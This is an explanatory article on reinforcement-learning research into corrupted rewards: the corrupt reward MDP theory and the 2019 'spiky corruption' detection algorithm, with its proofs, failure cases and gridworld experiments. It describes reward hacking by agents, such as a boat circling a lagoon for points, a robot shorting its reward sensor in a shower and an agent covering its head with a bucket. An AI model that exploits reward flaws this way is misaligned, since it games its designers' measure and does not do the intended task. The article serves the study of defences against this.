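# Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes: a 2018–2019 AI Safety Camp project on corrupted rewards

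## The corrupted-reward problem before the project, 2016–2018

Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh began *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* in 2018 at the second AI Safety Camp, a short programme for people new to AI safety research, and published it as a workshop paper in 2019. The project concerns agents that learn from rewards when some of those rewards are false. The four researchers claim that an agent can identify the false rewards without outside help if true rewards change gradually between similar situations and false ones stand out sharply.

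In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts in the current one, a reward function and a starting state. On a board of tiles, for instance, the states are the tiles, the actions are steps up, down, left or right, and the reward might be 50 for reaching a goal tile and −1 for every step on the way. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. Researchers usually measure how good a policy is by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than the best possible policy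 would.

All of this assumes that the reward measures what the designers want. A well-known counterexample is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

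A second, hypothetical example involves a hardware fault instead of a badly chosen score. It comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), the theoretical paper on which the 2018 project builds. A household robot steps into the shower, the water short-circuits its reward sensor, and the sensor reports the maximum reward for as long as the robot stands there. Like the boat, the robot does not directly see the true reward, which is the one its designers intend, and has only the observed reward to go on. Reward hacking is getting high observed reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what the designers intended.

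Ordinary noise is a much milder problem. If a sensor errs upwards as often as downwards, enough measurements will reveal the true value, and most reinforcement learning methods cope with that. The shower sensor reads the maximum on every visit, so more visits only add false evidence.

### The corrupt reward MDP

To study the problem mathematically, Everitt and colleagues defined the corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP. It has finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. Each state *s* has a true reward R(*s*). A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns that true reward into the observed reward C(*s*). In the shower the function returns 1 whatever the true reward may be. In a clean state it returns the true reward unchanged, and a state where the two rewards differ is corrupt. (The letter C stands for the corruption function in the 2017 paper and for the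 observed reward in the 2019 one; the later usage is the more convenient.)

The agent learns from C, but its regret is calculated only from R. Since the agent does not know which CRMDP it faces, Everitt and colleagues judged a policy by its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret across a class of possible CRMDPs. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does average regret per step.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this can look like an unfair test when they built small grid environments on the same principle. In one of them, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for every plant that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered. The test can seem unfair because the agent must somehow distinguish the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once. Leike and colleagues replied that real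 designers will put agents in such situations anyway, and that some algorithms can find the right behaviour despite a faulty reward. The first theorem of the 2017 paper shows that no algorithm can do so without some limit on the form the corruption takes.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest worst-case regret of any policy. Everitt and colleagues called this a No Free Lunch theorem, after older optimisation results of that name.

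The proof pairs every world with a second world in which the true reward is reversed. If the first world has true reward R(*s*), the second has R⁻(*s*) = 1 − R(*s*), so the best states become the worst. If the first world has corruption function *f*, which makes the observed reward C(*s*) = *f*(R(*s*)), the second has *f*⁻(*x*) = *f*(1 − *x*) in each state. Both worlds then produce identical observations, because *f*⁻(R⁻(*s*)) = *f*(R(*s*)) = C(*s*), and any policy behaves identically in both. A policy that collects true reward G over *t* steps in one world therefore collects *t* − G in the other.

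Let M and *m* be the most and the least true reward that a policy can collect in the world where the gap between them is widest. In the mirror world, the best achievable total is *t* − *m*. The policy's regret is M − G in the first world and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − G) = G − *m* in the second. These regrets add up to M − *m*, the greatest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half that maximum.

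The robot is therefore no safer avoiding the shower than standing in it. It could bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the false one, and the shower might be as good as it looks. Everitt and colleagues did not find the result surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, observed reward carries no information about true reward. The result is useful because it shows that anyone who hopes to solve the problem must state an assumption about how the two are related.

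### Why limiting the corruption is not enough

Everitt and colleagues assume a limit on the number of corrupt states. The designers may have ensured that some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory. The remaining states are risky, and at most *q* of them are corrupt.

They then added conditions that make the environment easy. The agent can reach any state from any other and stay there indefinitely. High rewards are plentiful. For every threshold δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more. They admitted that the ability to stay put rarely exists outside toy problems, but included it partly because failure in an easy environment is a stronger negative result than failure in a hard one.

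Everitt and colleagues examined two agents, and both fail. The first maximises observed reward, so it fails in the same way as the boat in the lagoon. The second is more sophisticated. It starts with a probability for every CRMDP it might be in, updates those probabilities as rewards come in, and maximises expected *true* reward, using observed reward only as evidence. If the evidence suggested that the shower was corrupt, this agent would stay out.

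Yet for both agents there are classes of CRMDPs that meet every condition above and in which average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of risky states. The construction again uses two worlds that produce the same observations. After exploring, the sophisticated agent settles on a favourite state. Suppose that a different state has the lowest observed reward. In the second world, only these two states are corrupt, and the favourite has a true reward of 1/*n*, the minimum, while the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart, so it goes to its favourite in both. The safe states don't help, because they all have the minimum reward in this construction.

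Two corrupt states can be enough to make the sophisticated agent fail badly, however large the environment is. With 1,000 risky states, corruption in two of them (0.2 percent) can make the agent lose 0.999 of a possible 1 in true reward at every step. This worst-case result rules out a guarantee of good performance, but it does not predict how the agent will usually do. Averaged over the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its own probabilities, the agent does as well as any policy could. The theorem holds for almost any starting probabilities, except some that are so even that the agent never comes to favour one state.

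### Decoupled feedback

In both constructions, the agent can observe a state's reward only while in that state, so it never receives evidence against a corrupt state's falsely high reward. The first solution Everitt and colleagues proposed is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent receive information about a state's reward while in a different state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how much reward standing in the shower is worth.

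Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. Here a corrupt state is one *from which* the agent gets false reports, whether about that state or the other. Suppose the agent sees the rewards (0, 1) from both states, meaning 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If the true rewards were anything else, both states would be corrupt, which the assumption excludes. The true rewards are therefore (0, 1).

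An ordinary reinforcement learner in the same position observes only a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It can rule out true rewards of (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. The possibilities (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) remain, because (0, 1) requires no corruption and the other two each require only one corrupt state.

The general condition is that the agent can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2*q* states. If it can observe the reward from more than 2*q* states and at most *q* of them are corrupt, most of the observations are correct, so the agent can take the majority value. (Two observations were enough in the example only because they agreed. If they had differed, the agent could not have told which was correct.) When the condition holds and the agent can reach every state, it learns the true reward function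 in a finite expected time and its average regret goes to zero. That time may still be long, since the bound in the proof grows exponentially with the time it takes to travel between the most distant states.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the condition fails as soon as any corruption is possible, because each state's reward is observed only from that state. Everitt and colleagues were more hopeful about agents that receive careful human evaluations, which could take place in safe states, and about agents that learn values from stories, which can describe almost any state from almost anywhere.

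Learning from a human's actions is a borderline case, because what a person does mostly reveals the value of nearby states. In one example, an agent systematically misreads the human's action in one of two states, so the human always appears to be trying to stay there. Either the human likes that state, or the human wants to leave and the agent's perception is faulty. Both explanations predict the same movements between the states, and an agent that considers corruption less likely settles permanently in the wrong state.

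The assumption suits faulty sensors best, because a broken sensor's errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. It suits mistaken evaluators much less, because someone who overrates the shower will do so whichever room the agent is in. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) nevertheless later applied the idea to human approval of an agent's actions.

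### Quantilisation

Richer feedback is often expensive or unavailable. For those cases, Everitt and colleagues turned to quantilisation, choosing at random among good options instead of taking the single best. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, had introduced the method. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantiliser as starting from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranking them by expected value and picking at random from the top few percent. If it picks from the top tenth, its expected harm is at most ten times that of sampling from the ordinary distribution. The protection therefore depends on how safe the ordinary actions are, and Taylor found that plain quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

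The version for CRMDPs chooses among states. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. In an easy environment with |S| states in all, the list contains at least (1 − δ)|S| of them. At most *q* of these are corrupt and, at worst, worthless, while the rest have a true reward of at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

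δ × (1 − *q* / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

A higher threshold δ selects better states but shortens the list, so corrupt states make up a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*q*/|S|), which keeps average regret to at most 1 − (1 − √(*q*/|S|))². This bound is about 0.06 if no more than 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, and 0.19 if no more than 1 percent are. Under the same conditions, the two agents of the previous theorem could have regret close to 1.

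Randomness helps against reward hacking because the corrupt states are the ones that a maximiser prefers. It would not help if corruption struck states at random. The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose that one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. An agent that mixes random actions into its behaviour will mostly end up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantiliser that chooses between the two states goes to each half the time.

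Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state and here acted at random one time in ten, and with a softmax variant that favours better-looking actions without always taking the best. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. Average true reward per step was as follows:

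| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile in all three settings. Its average observed reward, the only measure available to it, was high, at about 0.92. The quantilising agents had similar observed rewards, but their true rewards were far higher than Q-learning's when there were two or four goal tiles. In those settings, their results varied from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, because a run that happens to draw the corrupt tile stays on it.

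The row for one goal tile is harder to explain. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit the same two candidates, the goal and the corrupt tile, so an even draw should give about 0.45 at every threshold. The same calculation gives 0.60 for two goal tiles and 0.72 for four, close to the experimental results. But 0.133 and 0.049 are far too low, and Everitt and colleagues did not explain them. Perhaps the program departed from the definition. The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because on so small a grid the outcome depends almost entirely on the ratio of good tiles to corrupt ones.

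### What ordinary rewards might still reveal

Each approach has drawbacks. Decoupled feedback requires a source of information that an ordinary reinforcement learner lacks. Quantilisation works with ordinary rewards, but only where good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. The agent never finds out which states are corrupt, so it always risks settling in one. Everitt and colleagues also considered the general version of their quantilising agent, for environments where it cannot stay in one state, unsuitable for practical use.

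Everitt and colleagues concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning allows no crosschecking of rewards. This holds under their assumptions, which limit how many states are corrupt but leave one state's true reward unrelated to another's. If similar states had similar true rewards, the rewards observed in neighbouring states would be evidence about a state's true reward, even though the agent could observe each state's reward only while in that state. They came close to this idea when they listed as an open question what happens in an infinite environment where the agent must generalise from some states to others.

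They had also considered assuming that observed reward never differs from true reward by more than a small amount, but set this aside because all their examples violate it, the shower and the lagoon by a wide margin. Whether ordinary rewards could suffice under some other assumption remained open. The 2018 project proposed assuming that true rewards change only gradually, so that a large error should show up as a spike.

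## The spiky assumption and the detection algorithm, 2018–2019

The project took shape at the second AI Safety Camp. In the organisers' announcement, *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, Anne explained that participants would prepare online for seven weeks in groups of three to five, then spend ten days together in Prague, from 4 to 14 October 2018. Each group aimed to produce a research paper, a long blog post or a code repository.

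The "Corrupt Reward MDPs" team produced a paper and software. Their *safe grid agents* trains agents in small grid environments, and *safe grid gym* gives agents a standard interface to the environments of Leike and colleagues. The training software also supports agents that learn from a stronger agent and estimate how likely each state is to be corrupt. This resembles the decoupled feedback of Everitt and colleagues, so the team probably explored richer feedback too, but their paper does not use it.

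They presented the paper in Macao in August 2019, at a safety workshop of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The dblp bibliography lists it under *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, in a session on reinforcement learning safety. Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop the 2017 theory, also had papers in that session.

### Two ideas from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) informally treats this as a special case of reinforcement learning. The action is choosing a label, and the reward is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong label in the training data is therefore a false reward.

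Neural networks can learn well even when many of their training labels are wrong. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network to read handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one. The network still classified more than 90 percent of test images correctly. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found that a network's answer tends to match the most common label among similar training examples. If the errors are thinly spread, that label is usually still the correct one. This robustness suggested to Mancuso and colleagues that some CRMDPs beyond those studied in 2017 might be solvable.

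The other idea came from research on fairness. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed that a fair classifier, such as one that decides university admissions, treats similar people similarly. They assumed a distance that measures how different two people are for the task, and required that the two people's chances of each outcome differ by no more than that distance. This requirement is a Lipschitz condition, which Mancuso and colleagues applied to rewards instead of decisions.

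### The conditions for spiky corruption

Mancuso and colleagues start from a CRMDP and add a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two states *x* and *y*. They also add a Lipschitz violation measure, LV, which scores how badly a state's observed reward breaks the Lipschitz condition against a given set of states. The score can never fall when the set grows. The result is a Spiky CRMDP if it meets three conditions:

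1. At least one state is clean.
2. True rewards satisfy the Lipschitz condition: |R(*x*) − R(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair of states.
3. Every corrupt state, scored against the clean states only, has a higher LV than any clean state has when scored against all states.

The comparison in condition 3 is deliberately asymmetric. A corrupt state must stand out through its disagreements with clean states alone, while a clean state's score also includes its disagreements with corrupt states.

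Mancuso and colleagues propose two versions of LV. The number of Lipschitz violations (NLV) counts the states in the set whose observed reward is too different from that of *x*, meaning those for which |C(*x*) − C(*y*)| > *d*(*x*, *y*). The total Lipschitz violation (TLV) also takes account of how large each violation is. For a finite set A, it is

TLV(*x*, A) = the sum, over all *y* in A, of max{0, |C(*x*) − C(*y*)| − *d*(*x*, *y*)}.

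The published formula has "min" where this one has "max". That must be a slip, because with "min" every violation would contribute zero and the total could never be positive. Mancuso and colleagues describe TLV in words as adding up the sizes of the violations, which requires "max".

### The Corners grid

One of their test environments, Corners, is a board of 25 cells. The goal is at the top left and the agent starts at the bottom right. A cell's true reward is 10 minus its row distance or column distance from the goal, whichever is larger. Two corners have a true reward of 6 but show 11. The observed rewards are as follows, with true rewards in brackets where they differ:

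| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 (goal) | 9 | 8 | 7 | **11** (6) |
| Row 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 5 | **11** (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 (start) |

The distance between two cells is the Manhattan distance, the number of steps up, down, left or right from one to the other. True rewards satisfy the Lipschitz condition because they change by at most 1 with each step.

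The false corners do not fit this pattern. The top right corner shows 11 and the cell below it shows 6, a difference of 5 across a distance of 1, so this pair violates the condition by 4. Each false corner violates the condition with eight clean cells, by a total of 17. The two corners do not violate it with each other, since both show 11.

Many clean cells also have violations, but only with the corners. Fourteen have one each, and the starting cell has two, one with each corner. The highest TLV of any clean cell is 4. Condition 3 therefore holds for both measures, by 8 to 2 for NLV and 17 to 4 for TLV.

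### The detection algorithm

A simple rule that marked every state with a violation would wrongly include 15 clean cells on this board. The algorithm avoids this by scoring states a second time as it removes suspects:

1. Score every state against all states, and sort the states from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Start an empty list of suspects.
3. Take the next state in the order and score it again, this time only against states that are not on the list.
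4. If the new score is zero, stop and return the list. Otherwise, add the state to the list and go back to step 3.

On Corners, the algorithm checks the two false corners first. It finds eight violations for one of them and adds it to the list. The other still has eight violations, so the algorithm adds it too. The starting cell is next. Both of its violations were with the false corners, so its new score is zero and the algorithm stops, having listed exactly the two corrupt states.

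Proposition 1 of the paper states that the algorithm returns exactly the corrupt states of any finite Spiky CRMDP. The proof has three steps.

First, every corrupt state comes before every clean state in the order. LV never falls when the set grows, so a corrupt state's score against all states is at least as high as its score against the clean states alone. By condition 3, its score against the clean states already exceeds the score of any clean state.

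Second, the algorithm does not stop too early. While it is working through corrupt states, the list contains no clean ones, so every clean state remains available for comparison. A corrupt state's new score is therefore at least its score against the clean states, which is greater than zero by condition 3.

Third, the algorithm stops at the first clean state it reaches. By then all the corrupt states are on the list and only clean ones are left for comparison. Clean states show their true rewards, which satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so the score is zero. Condition 1 guarantees that a clean state exists.

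This last step relies on the score being zero when there are no violations, which the formal definition of LV does not require. A measure that added 1 to every score would satisfy the definition, but the algorithm would never stop and return its list. NLV and TLV are both zero when there are no violations, so the proof holds for them.

### How this escapes the No Free Lunch theorem

The No Free Lunch theorem relies on pairs of worlds that look identical to the agent but have opposite true rewards. Proposition 1 limits which pairs are possible. The algorithm uses only the observed rewards, the distance and LV, so it returns the same list of corrupt states in any two worlds that share them. If both worlds are spiky, the list is correct in both, so the two worlds have the same corrupt states.

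The Lipschitz condition alone would not achieve this. Reversing all true rewards leaves the size of the differences between them unchanged, so if a world satisfies condition 2, its mirror image does too. Condition 3 excludes most mirror worlds.

In Corners, for example, suppose that the observed rewards stay the same, but each cell's true reward becomes 16 minus its old value, so that 10 becomes 6 and 6 becomes 10. Now only the five cells with an observed reward of 8 are clean. The goal has an observed reward of 10 but a true reward of 6, so it is corrupt and would have to stand out against the clean cells for the spiky assumption to hold. Its score is zero because its observed reward is only 2 higher than theirs and all of them are at least two steps away, so the mirror world is not spiky.

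An agent that knows it is in a Spiky CRMDP can therefore rule out this mirror world, but it still does not learn the exact true rewards of the corrupt states. On Corners, the Lipschitz condition narrows the true reward of each false corner to between 6 and 7.

### Three ways detection can fail

Everything so far depends on the conditions being true. The following examples, which do not come from the paper, violate them in different ways.

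The algorithm can miss corruption that increases gradually. For example, suppose ten states lie in a row, one step apart, and all have a true reward of 0. The observed reward is 0 in the first five states and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the last five. No two observed rewards differ by more than the distance between their states, so every score is zero and the algorithm returns an empty list. An agent that relied on this result would head for the last state, where the error is greatest. A better algorithm could not detect the corruption either, because a row in which all these rewards were true would look the same and would meet all three conditions.

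The algorithm can fail when most states are corrupt. Suppose there are eight states, each at distance 1 from all the others, with a true reward of 0. Three are clean and show 0, while five are corrupt and show 100. Each clean state has five violations and each corrupt state has three, so the algorithm checks the clean states first and marks all three as corrupt. The remaining five all show the same reward, so it stops without marking any of them.

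For both NLV and TLV, the conditions can hold only if clean states outnumber corrupt ones. For NLV, condition 3 means that each corrupt state is involved in more violations between corrupt and clean states than any clean state is. Each of these violations involves one state of each kind, so there must be fewer corrupt states than clean ones. On Corners there are 16 of these violations, eight for each of the two corners, spread over 15 clean cells. The same argument works for TLV with sizes in place of counts. Everitt and colleagues limited the number of corrupt states explicitly, whereas here a limit follows from condition 3.

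However, the algorithm can fail even when corrupt states are a minority overall. Suppose that a row of 100 states has a true reward of 0 everywhere, but 11 neighbouring states in the middle show 3. Of these 11, only the two outermost states at each end have any violations. The seven in between are at least three steps from the nearest clean state, so they look normal. At the edges, the clean states have as many violations as the corrupt ones, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which side's rewards are false.

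Drory and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained on wrong labels. When they changed 20 percent of the labels of handwritten digits at random, accuracy stayed close to 100 percent. When they changed the same share in concentrated groups, giving every example in a group the same wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80 percent. They give the example of a person who labels every poodle as a cat, which makes the most common label near a poodle wrong. Both methods use a data point's neighbours to assess it, so they are vulnerable when the neighbours share its error.

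Finally, the true reward can itself be spiky. Suppose a board of 25 cells has a true reward of 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with no corruption. Under the Manhattan distance, no cell is more than eight steps from the goal, so the goal violates the Lipschitz condition against all 24 other cells. The algorithm marks the goal as corrupt and stops, and the agent loses the only positive reward on the board. This is a serious problem because designers often reward an agent only when it completes a task.

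### Choosing the distance

Mancuso and colleagues handle cases like the genuine spike by choosing a suitable distance. Designers should construct the distance, which need not be physical, so that true rewards are smooth and false ones are not. In the last example, designers could set the distance between the goal and every other cell to 10. The true rewards would then satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and the algorithm would not mark the goal as corrupt.

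That solution requires the designers to know where the goal is. If it could be anywhere, they would have to set every distance to at least 10, and the algorithm would then miss any false reward that exceeded the others by 10 or less. Even if the designers know where the goal is, the solution means that the algorithm would not detect a false reward of 10 there.

The designers therefore need to know how much the true reward can change between any two states. This requires less knowledge than the true reward itself, since someone might be confident that no two neighbouring cells on Corners differ by more than 1 without knowing the true reward of any cell. The estimate doesn't have to be exact either. If the designers multiplied all the distances on Corners by any number that is at least 1 and less than 4, both measures would still separate the false corners from the clean cells. If they multiplied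 the distances by 5, the algorithm would find nothing, and if they halved them, the true rewards would break the Lipschitz condition.

They also need reason to believe that the errors are steeper than this limit. That is plausible for the robot in the shower, whose sensor jumps to its maximum as soon as the water reaches it. It is less clear for the boat in the lagoon, which went wrong by hitting the same targets over and over. Hitting those targets earns points in the same way as hitting targets elsewhere on the course, so the reward for a single hit might not stand out.

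Dwork and colleagues faced much the same objection and described justifying access to the distance as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and that the public could debate and refine it. A distance for rewards is harder to settle by agreement because condition 2 is a factual claim about the true reward. If that claim is wrong, Proposition 1's guarantee no longer applies.

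Mancuso and colleagues recommended that future work let agents learn the distance, either from the states and rewards they encounter or by also asking about true rewards. Learning it from observed rewards alone is risky because an agent could take a false spike as evidence that true rewards change sharply at that point. Asking a supervisor would reduce this risk but require the outside information that the spiky assumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

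## Learning despite corruption, and the gridworld tests, 2019

An agent that has found the corrupt states can ignore their rewards, but it still needs values to use in their place. If it treated every corrupt state as worthless, it might avoid a good one. Mancuso and colleagues use the clean states to narrow down what each corrupt state can be worth, then work out how well an agent can do with that information.

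### Limits on the true reward

By the Lipschitz condition, no state's true reward can differ from the reward shown in a clean state by more than the distance between the two. Every clean state therefore sets a lower and an upper limit on the true reward of a state *x*. The tightest of these limits are

lb(*x*) = the highest value of C(*y*) − *d*(*x*, *y*) over all clean states *y*,

ub(*x*) = the lowest value of C(*y*) + *d*(*x*, *y*) over all clean states *y*.

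The top right corner of the Corners grid shows 11. The cells to its left and below it are each one step away. The left one shows 7, so the corner must be worth at least 6, and the lower one shows 6, so the corner can be worth at most 7. No other clean cell narrows the range further. The goal, for example, shows 10 from four steps away, which again gives a minimum of 6. So lb is 6 and ub is 7, and the true reward is 6.

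In a clean state, both limits on the true reward equal the observed reward. In a corrupt state, the gap between them is at most twice the distance to the nearest clean state. The true reward can therefore be estimated closely in an isolated corrupt state, but it may remain very uncertain in the middle of a large corrupt region.

### A bound on regret

Proposition 2 uses these limits to bound regret. The argument takes three steps:

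1. A policy's total true reward is at least the total of lb over the states it visits.
2. No policy, including the best one, can collect more true reward than the highest total of ub that any policy could reach.
3. Regret is the best policy's true total minus the agent's own, so it is at most the second of these figures minus the first.

If the environment involves chance, the same argument applies to average totals. The agent can calculate both figures without knowing the true rewards of the corrupt states, and it can minimize the bound by choosing the policy with the highest total of lb.

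On Corners the bound is zero. Suppose an episode lasts eight steps, just long enough to walk from the start to the goal. The best route zigzags up the diagonal and collects 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, a total of 64. All these cells are clean, so the total of lb is also 64. The alternative is to walk to a false corner and stay there, which would earn only 53 even if the corner were worth its maximum of 7. The agent can therefore be certain that the diagonal is best without knowing exactly what the corners are worth.

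Mancuso and colleagues write in their abstract that they "fully characterize the regret bound" of a Spiky CRMDP, but concede in the body of the paper that the bound is "not particularly useful as a theoretical result". The second description is more accurate. Designers can calculate the quantilisation bound of Everitt and colleagues in advance because it requires only the share of states that might be corrupt, whereas the Spiky CRMDP bound depends on where the corrupt states are and what surrounds them.

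The bound can also be much too pessimistic. Suppose every policy has to pass once through the same corrupt state, whose true reward could be anything from 2 to 8. This reward adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it cannot cause any regret. But the bound uses 8 for the best policy and 2 for the agent's, which adds 6 to the possible regret.

Mancuso and colleagues propose a more practical use for the bound, which is to help an agent decide which states to ask a supervisor about. If the agent can ask for the true reward of only a few states, it should choose questions whose answers would reduce the bound. On Corners, where the bound is 0, it would gain nothing by asking. But if a false corner could be worth as much as 12, staying there might earn 78, and the bound would rise to 14, making it worthwhile to ask about that corner. The answer could also narrow the limits on other corrupt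 states nearby, because the agent could then use the corner as it uses a clean state. This would combine the spiky assumption with decoupled feedback, since the agent could ask about the corner from anywhere on the board.

### When the agent needs no supervisor

Proposition 3 concerns environments in which the best policy avoids corrupt states. An ordinary learning algorithm can find the best policy there once the false rewards are removed.

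To see why, suppose the agent replaces the observed reward of every corrupt state with lb and leaves the clean states alone. No state's corrected reward then exceeds its true reward, so no policy's corrected total exceeds its true total. The two totals are equal for an optimal policy that visits only clean states. A policy that maximises corrected reward has a corrected total at least as high as that optimal policy's, and its own true total is at least as high as its corrected total. It is therefore also optimal, and its regret is zero. Any other replacement that never exceeds the true reward would work equally well.

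The proof needs a best policy that *always* avoids corrupt states, because the result can fail if the best policy sometimes lands in one by chance. Suppose policy A leads half the time to a clean state worth 10 and half the time to a corrupt state worth 8, for which lb is only 4. Its average true reward is 9, but its average corrected reward is 7. Policy B always leads to a clean state worth 8. An agent that maximises corrected reward therefore chooses B and gets 1 less true reward on average than it would with A.

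### Checking one trajectory at a time

The detection algorithm described so far compares all the states in the environment, but a learning agent has no reward data at first and may never visit most states in a large environment. Algorithm 2 instead checks one trajectory (the sequence of states and rewards from a single run) at a time. It looks for corrupt states in that trajectory and corrects their rewards before the learning algorithm uses them. An appendix to the paper describes a way to reduce the memory detection uses.

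This convenience requires a stronger assumption. Condition 3 compares corrupt and clean states across the whole environment, whereas the new condition, 3′, requires corrupt states to stand out within each trajectory. Condition 3 can hold without 3′. For example, if a trajectory contains one corrupt state and one clean state that violate the Lipschitz condition with each other, each has one violation, so the agent can conclude that one of the two rewards is false but can't tell which.

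By the earlier counting argument, condition 3′ can hold only if clean states outnumber corrupt ones in every trajectory that contains a corrupt state. An environment with very few corrupt states could fail this requirement if they lay close together, because an agent might spend a whole run among them.

It also matters whether repeated visits to a state count once or several times. On Corners, an agent that maximises observed reward walks straight along the edge to a false corner and stays there. Over eight steps, its trajectory contains four clean cells, including the starting cell, and then five visits to the corner. The corner violates the Lipschitz condition with all four clean cells.

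If repeated visits count once, the corner has four violations and each clean cell has one. The algorithm checks the corner first, marks it as corrupt and stops at the next cell. If each visit counts separately, the corner still has four violations, but each clean cell has five, one for every visit to the corner. The algorithm then checks the clean cells first and marks all four as corrupt. That leaves only the corner, with no other cell to compare it against, so the algorithm keeps its false reward. Adding up the sizes of the violations does not help, because the total is 10 for the corner and 20 for the clean cell beside it.

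Under the second way of counting, an agent could therefore hide a false reward by staying on it. Counting each state once prevents this on this board. The false corners are eight steps apart and each is four steps from the start, so an eight-step run can reach only one of them. A clean cell can then have at most one violation, while the false corner the agent reaches must have at least two, one with the starting cell and one with the cell through which the agent enters.

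### The experiments

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two grids, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the learning algorithm. PPO is a standard method that collects a batch of experience and uses it directly to train the policy towards higher expected reward, according to the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch. It limits how much each update can change the policy, which helps keep learning stable.

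The first grid is Corners. The second, OnTheWay, has the same false corners and two more false cells nearer the middle, at row 2, column 3 and row 3, column 2. These two also show 11 and lie on the way to the goal, so an agent that refused to enter any corrupt cell would have to take a worse route.

Ordinary PPO trained on the corrupt rewards earned an observed reward of 73 per episode and a true reward of 48. With the new method, PPO trained on the same corrupt rewards earned a true reward of 64, the same as ordinary PPO trained on the true rewards.

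The new method took longer to get there. As a sanity check, Mancuso and colleagues also ran it with the corruption taken out. The numbers of training episodes were as follows:

| Training | Corners | OnTheWay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, true rewards | 31,410 | 45,310 |
| New method, corruption taken out | 32,250 | 51,750 |
| New method, corrupt rewards | 57,000 | 94,380 |

With corrupt rewards, the new method needed about 1.8 times as many episodes as ordinary PPO with true rewards on Corners and 2.1 times as many on OnTheWay. Without corruption, it needed 3 percent more on Corners and 14 percent more on OnTheWay. Most of the extra episodes therefore seem to come from learning around the false rewards rather than from running the checks.

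One likely reason is that the limits on a corrupt state's reward vary between trajectories. An agent that reaches the bottom left corner along the bottom edge has seen only clean cells with a reward of 6, so the corner's lower limit is 5. An agent that arrives from above has also seen a reward of 7, which raises the limit to 6. If the agent uses these limits as replacement rewards, the corner's reward changes between episodes, which makes learning harder.

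### Checking the figures

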